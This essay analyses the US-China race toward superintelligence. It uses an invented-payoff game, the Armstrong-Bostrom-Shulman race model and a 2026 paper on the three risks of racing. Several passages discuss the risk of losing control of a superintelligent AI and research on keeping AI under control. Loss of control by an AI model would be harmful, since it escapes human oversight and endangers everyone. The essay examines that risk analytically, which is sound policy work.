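**A country in the lead can use part of its lead for safety work.** A country six months ahead can take three of those months to test and correct its systems and still finish first, which a country level with its rival can't do. Aschenbrenner wrote that a healthy lead gives "room to maneuver", including for extra alignment work at the most dangerous moment. Trump may have meant something similar when he said that winning would help address the risks.

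The claim that defeat would be permanent depends on the dominance doctrine, which is disputed, and it is far from clear that Chinese leaders are trying to reach superintelligence first. Still, it would be reasonable to make large sacrifices to avoid even a modest chance of permanent defeat.

Verification is difficult but not hopeless. Very large training runs need chips, buildings and power that inspectors could look for, although China could hide a small cluster. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let more people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If they are right, verification is easier now than it will be later, which is a reason to negotiate early.

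The claim that a lead in AI gives time to work on safety is the hardest to reconcile with what Trump did. A lead helps safety in this way only if whoever is ahead slows down at some point, and Amodei was in effect asking Trump to do that. If America was "leading by a lot", as Trump said, a short delay was less risky. CSIS measures the lead in months, which makes a delay riskier but also makes it doubtful that the lead will last long enough to be useful. A supporter of the race could still say that September was too early, but they should then be able to say what evidence would show that it was time to slow down.

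### A worked game

Simple game theory can show which beliefs the race argument depends on. Suppose the United States and China each choose either to be careful or to race. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that winning is worth 100, a rival's win is worth 20, and a disaster, such as losing control of AI, is worth 0 to both.

If both countries make the same choice, each wins half the time. A country that races alone wins 90 per cent of the time. The chance of disaster is 5 per cent if both are careful, 25 per cent if one races and 45 per cent if both do. An American official would then expect these payoffs:

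- Both are careful: (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) × 0.95 = 57.
- America races alone: (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20) × 0.75 = 69.
- China races alone: (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20) × 0.75 = 21.
- Both race: (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) × 0.55 = 33.

The table gives America's payoff first and China's second.

| | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America is careful** | 57, 57 | 21, 69 |
| **America races** | 69, 21 | 33, 33 |

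America does better by racing whatever China does. Its payoff is 69 instead of 57 if China is careful, and 33 instead of 21 if China races. The same is true of China, so both race and each gets 33, although each would have had 57 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Given these payoffs, Trump's refusal to slow AI makes sense if only America's interests are considered, but the result is bad for everyone.

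Whether racing alone beats mutual care depends on *p*, the chance of disaster when one country races. A country that races alone can expect 92 if there is no disaster, so its expected value is 92 × (1 − *p*). This is more than the 57 expected from mutual care only if *p* is below 38 per cent.

At 40 per cent, for example, racing alone is worth about 55, so America would rather be careful if China is. But if China races, being careful is worth about 17 and joining the race is worth 33. Each country now wants to do what the other does. America would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would be careful before being careful itself, which is why verification matters so much in this version. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this kind. They reason that a state that believes in superintelligence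 strongly enough to race for it should also see how dangerous the race is.

If the danger returns to its original 25 per cent and a rival's win is worth 60 instead of 20, America does better by being careful whatever China does. If China is careful, America gets 76 by being careful and 72 by racing. If China races, America gets 48 by being careful and 44 by racing. America would therefore not need to trust or inspect China. Care becomes the better choice once a rival's win is worth more than 50.

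In this game, how bad a Chinese victory would be matters even more than whether China can be trusted. The phrase "whoever wins AI wins" does not distinguish between two kinds of Chinese victory. A permanent dictatorship would be worth very little to Americans, perhaps less than 20, while a world in which Chinese companies sell most of the AI and America remains free and safe might be worth far more than 60.

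Official claims matter because they change the beliefs used in the calculation. Someone who believes that disasters are "things that won't happen" might put the chance of one at 5 per cent whatever anyone does. If both governments believed that, each would expect 57 from a race, the same as from mutual care, and about 87 from racing alone. Both would therefore race, and if the original numbers were right, each would get 33. Lowering the value of a rival's win to 0 has a similar effect, raising the advantage of racing alone over mutual care from 12 points to 20.

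People who warn about AI could also persuade a government to give up a valuable lead needlessly if they exaggerate the danger. Nobody has a reliable figure for *p*. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who wrote in 2023 that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

The game is highly simplified, with one round and only two players, although several American companies are also racing each other. Players cannot slow down partially, and their racing always adds to the danger. In reality, a leader that actually used its margin to improve safety might cut the risk of racing alone from 25 to 15 per cent, which would raise its payoff from 69 to 78.

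### How much safety a lead can buy

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this last point in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), one of the first formal models of an AI race. Each team in their model has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

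A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by a margin *d*. The rival can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − *d*. If it holds back, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*. It will hold back as long as:

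(1 − *e*) × *s* ≥ *s* − *d*, which means *s* ≤ *d* / *e*.

The leader can therefore take precautions up to *d* / *e* without tempting the rival to overtake. In the worked game, a rival's win is worth 20 or 60 out of 100, which corresponds to enmity of 0.8 or 0.4.

| Leader's margin | Chance the AI is safe, enmity 0.8 | Chance the AI is safe, enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.5 per cent | 25 per cent |
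| 0.2 | 25 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 0.4 | 50 per cent | 100 per cent |

This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a bigger lead allows more safety. But halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. A government that widens its lead by 50 per cent but doubles enmity by telling everyone that the loser loses everything would end up with less safety than before.

More competitors also make the race more dangerous. Suppose that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, enmity is 1, and no team knows even its own capability. Each team then chooses a safety level of one half if there are two teams, and one fifth if there are five. The companies that agreed with Amodei also compete with one another, although Trump describes a race between two countries. A waiver that let the companies coordinate would bring the number of teams closer to two.

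Surprisingly, the winner's average safety level falls from one half to one third if each team learns its own capability but not the other's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble by cutting precautions. Whether this counts against Bessent's call for transparency depends on what governments reveal. They could make restraint possible by showing rivals that they are keeping their promises, but revealing how capable they are could encourage a rival to gamble.

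The main objection to the model is that it treats safety only as a disadvantage. In practice, an unreliable AI system can lose customers, and an army may not want to use it, so some safety work also helps a company win. The model also fixes each team's capability in advance and doesn't let the teams negotiate. Its numbers shouldn't be taken as predictions, but they show that a lead alone does not determine how careful the leader can be.

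### What talk of a race can do

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, separates the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race and those of somebody winning it. Even if nobody is racing yet, the rhetoric can encourage people to cut corners and can make careful public discussion harder. It can also start a race by prompting other governments to respond. An actual race adds pressure on safety and a risk of conflict. Whoever wins could end up with too much power.

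They suggest describing AI as a shared project that could benefit everyone and ask researchers to help make that case. This would matter in the worked game if it persuaded each country that a rival's success was worth more than 50.

The Cold War missile race is a well-known precedent for a race that rested partly on a mistake. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. The United States turned out to be ahead, but by the time this was clear, both countries had further reasons to build more missiles.

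One could reasonably reply that words are a small part of the problem. China's leaders announced their ambitions for AI in 2017, and they probably learn more about American intentions from export controls than from any remark at a golf tournament. A real competition would continue even if governments stopped calling it a race, and changing the language might do harm if it led a government to miss a genuine threat.

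The reply is weaker when an official's words are the policy. In mid-September, Trump told companies, Congress and China that the United States would not slow down, and each could plan accordingly even though he issued no order. It is hard to know how much difference this made. Xi responded publicly by asking for safeguards rather than announcing a race, but his private instructions to Chinese companies might be different.

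### The three dangers of racing

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall et al., October 2026) quotes and responds to Trump's September posts. It argues that a country that races to superintelligence could lose the race, start a war, or lose control of the AI.

The danger of losing is the simplest. At most one country can win, and it might not be the one that started the race.

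AI makes war more likely because its capabilities are hard to measure. Governments can count planes, but they may disagree about what a model or a cyber weapon can do, so two countries might each expect to win the same war. A country might also strike first if it feared that a rival could soon find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

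According to the paper, neither country is likely to attack a nuclear-armed rival over data centres while superintelligence is still hypothetical. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to prepare for losing control of it. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and other researchers think espionage would soon erase any lead. If they are right, the fear of a first strike and the expected benefit of winning the race are both exaggerated.

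Unlike earlier arms races, an AI race carries the risk of losing control of the technology. Unsafe AI is quicker to build than safe AI, so a race favours whoever is least careful. Secrecy increases this risk because outsiders can't point out mistakes. The paper quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who think losing is unacceptable might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control". Tolerating such a risk would be rational in the worked game, where racing alone is worthwhile at a 25 per cent chance of disaster.

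Rendall and colleagues also respond to Aschenbrenner. They argue that his plan assumes China would not attack before America built superintelligence, and that America could then make China accept its safety rules or disarm it without intolerable losses. The plan also assumes that a monopoly on superintelligence would not help an American president become a dictator, and that the US government would want to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants to do so. The September refusal is good evidence that they are right about the administration, though the testing of frontier models for cyber risks is some evidence against their view.

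The administration's chip policy raises a different doubt. Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, and Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not consistently been racing. A government that thought a Chinese victory would be permanent would be unlikely to help Chinese companies train better models. Sacks answers that chip sales keep the world dependent on American technology. That is a sensible aim in an ongoing commercial competition, but it is hard to reconcile with the belief that one country could win permanently.

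Supporters of the race can still make a strong argument that China's leaders, even if they are not racing now, could change their minds much faster than the United States could rebuild a lost lead. Graham Allison, who studies great power rivalry at Harvard, calls AI part of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen" and says the United States can win. Even someone who doubts that China wants superintelligence might want some insurance against being wrong. Both a lead and research on keeping AI under control provide insurance, but the case for racing is little help in deciding how much to spend on each.

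Rendall and colleagues are doubtful about strict limits on superintelligence because they are hard to verify. They put more hope in shared safety research. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It did so because a stolen or accidentally launched Soviet weapon would have endangered Americans too. Sharing a method for keeping AI under control would be similar, since no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

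The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably could also make it a better hacker or weapons designer, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Singer's limits on what to share are meant to address this problem. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described in November is a modest version of the same idea and does not require either country to slow down.
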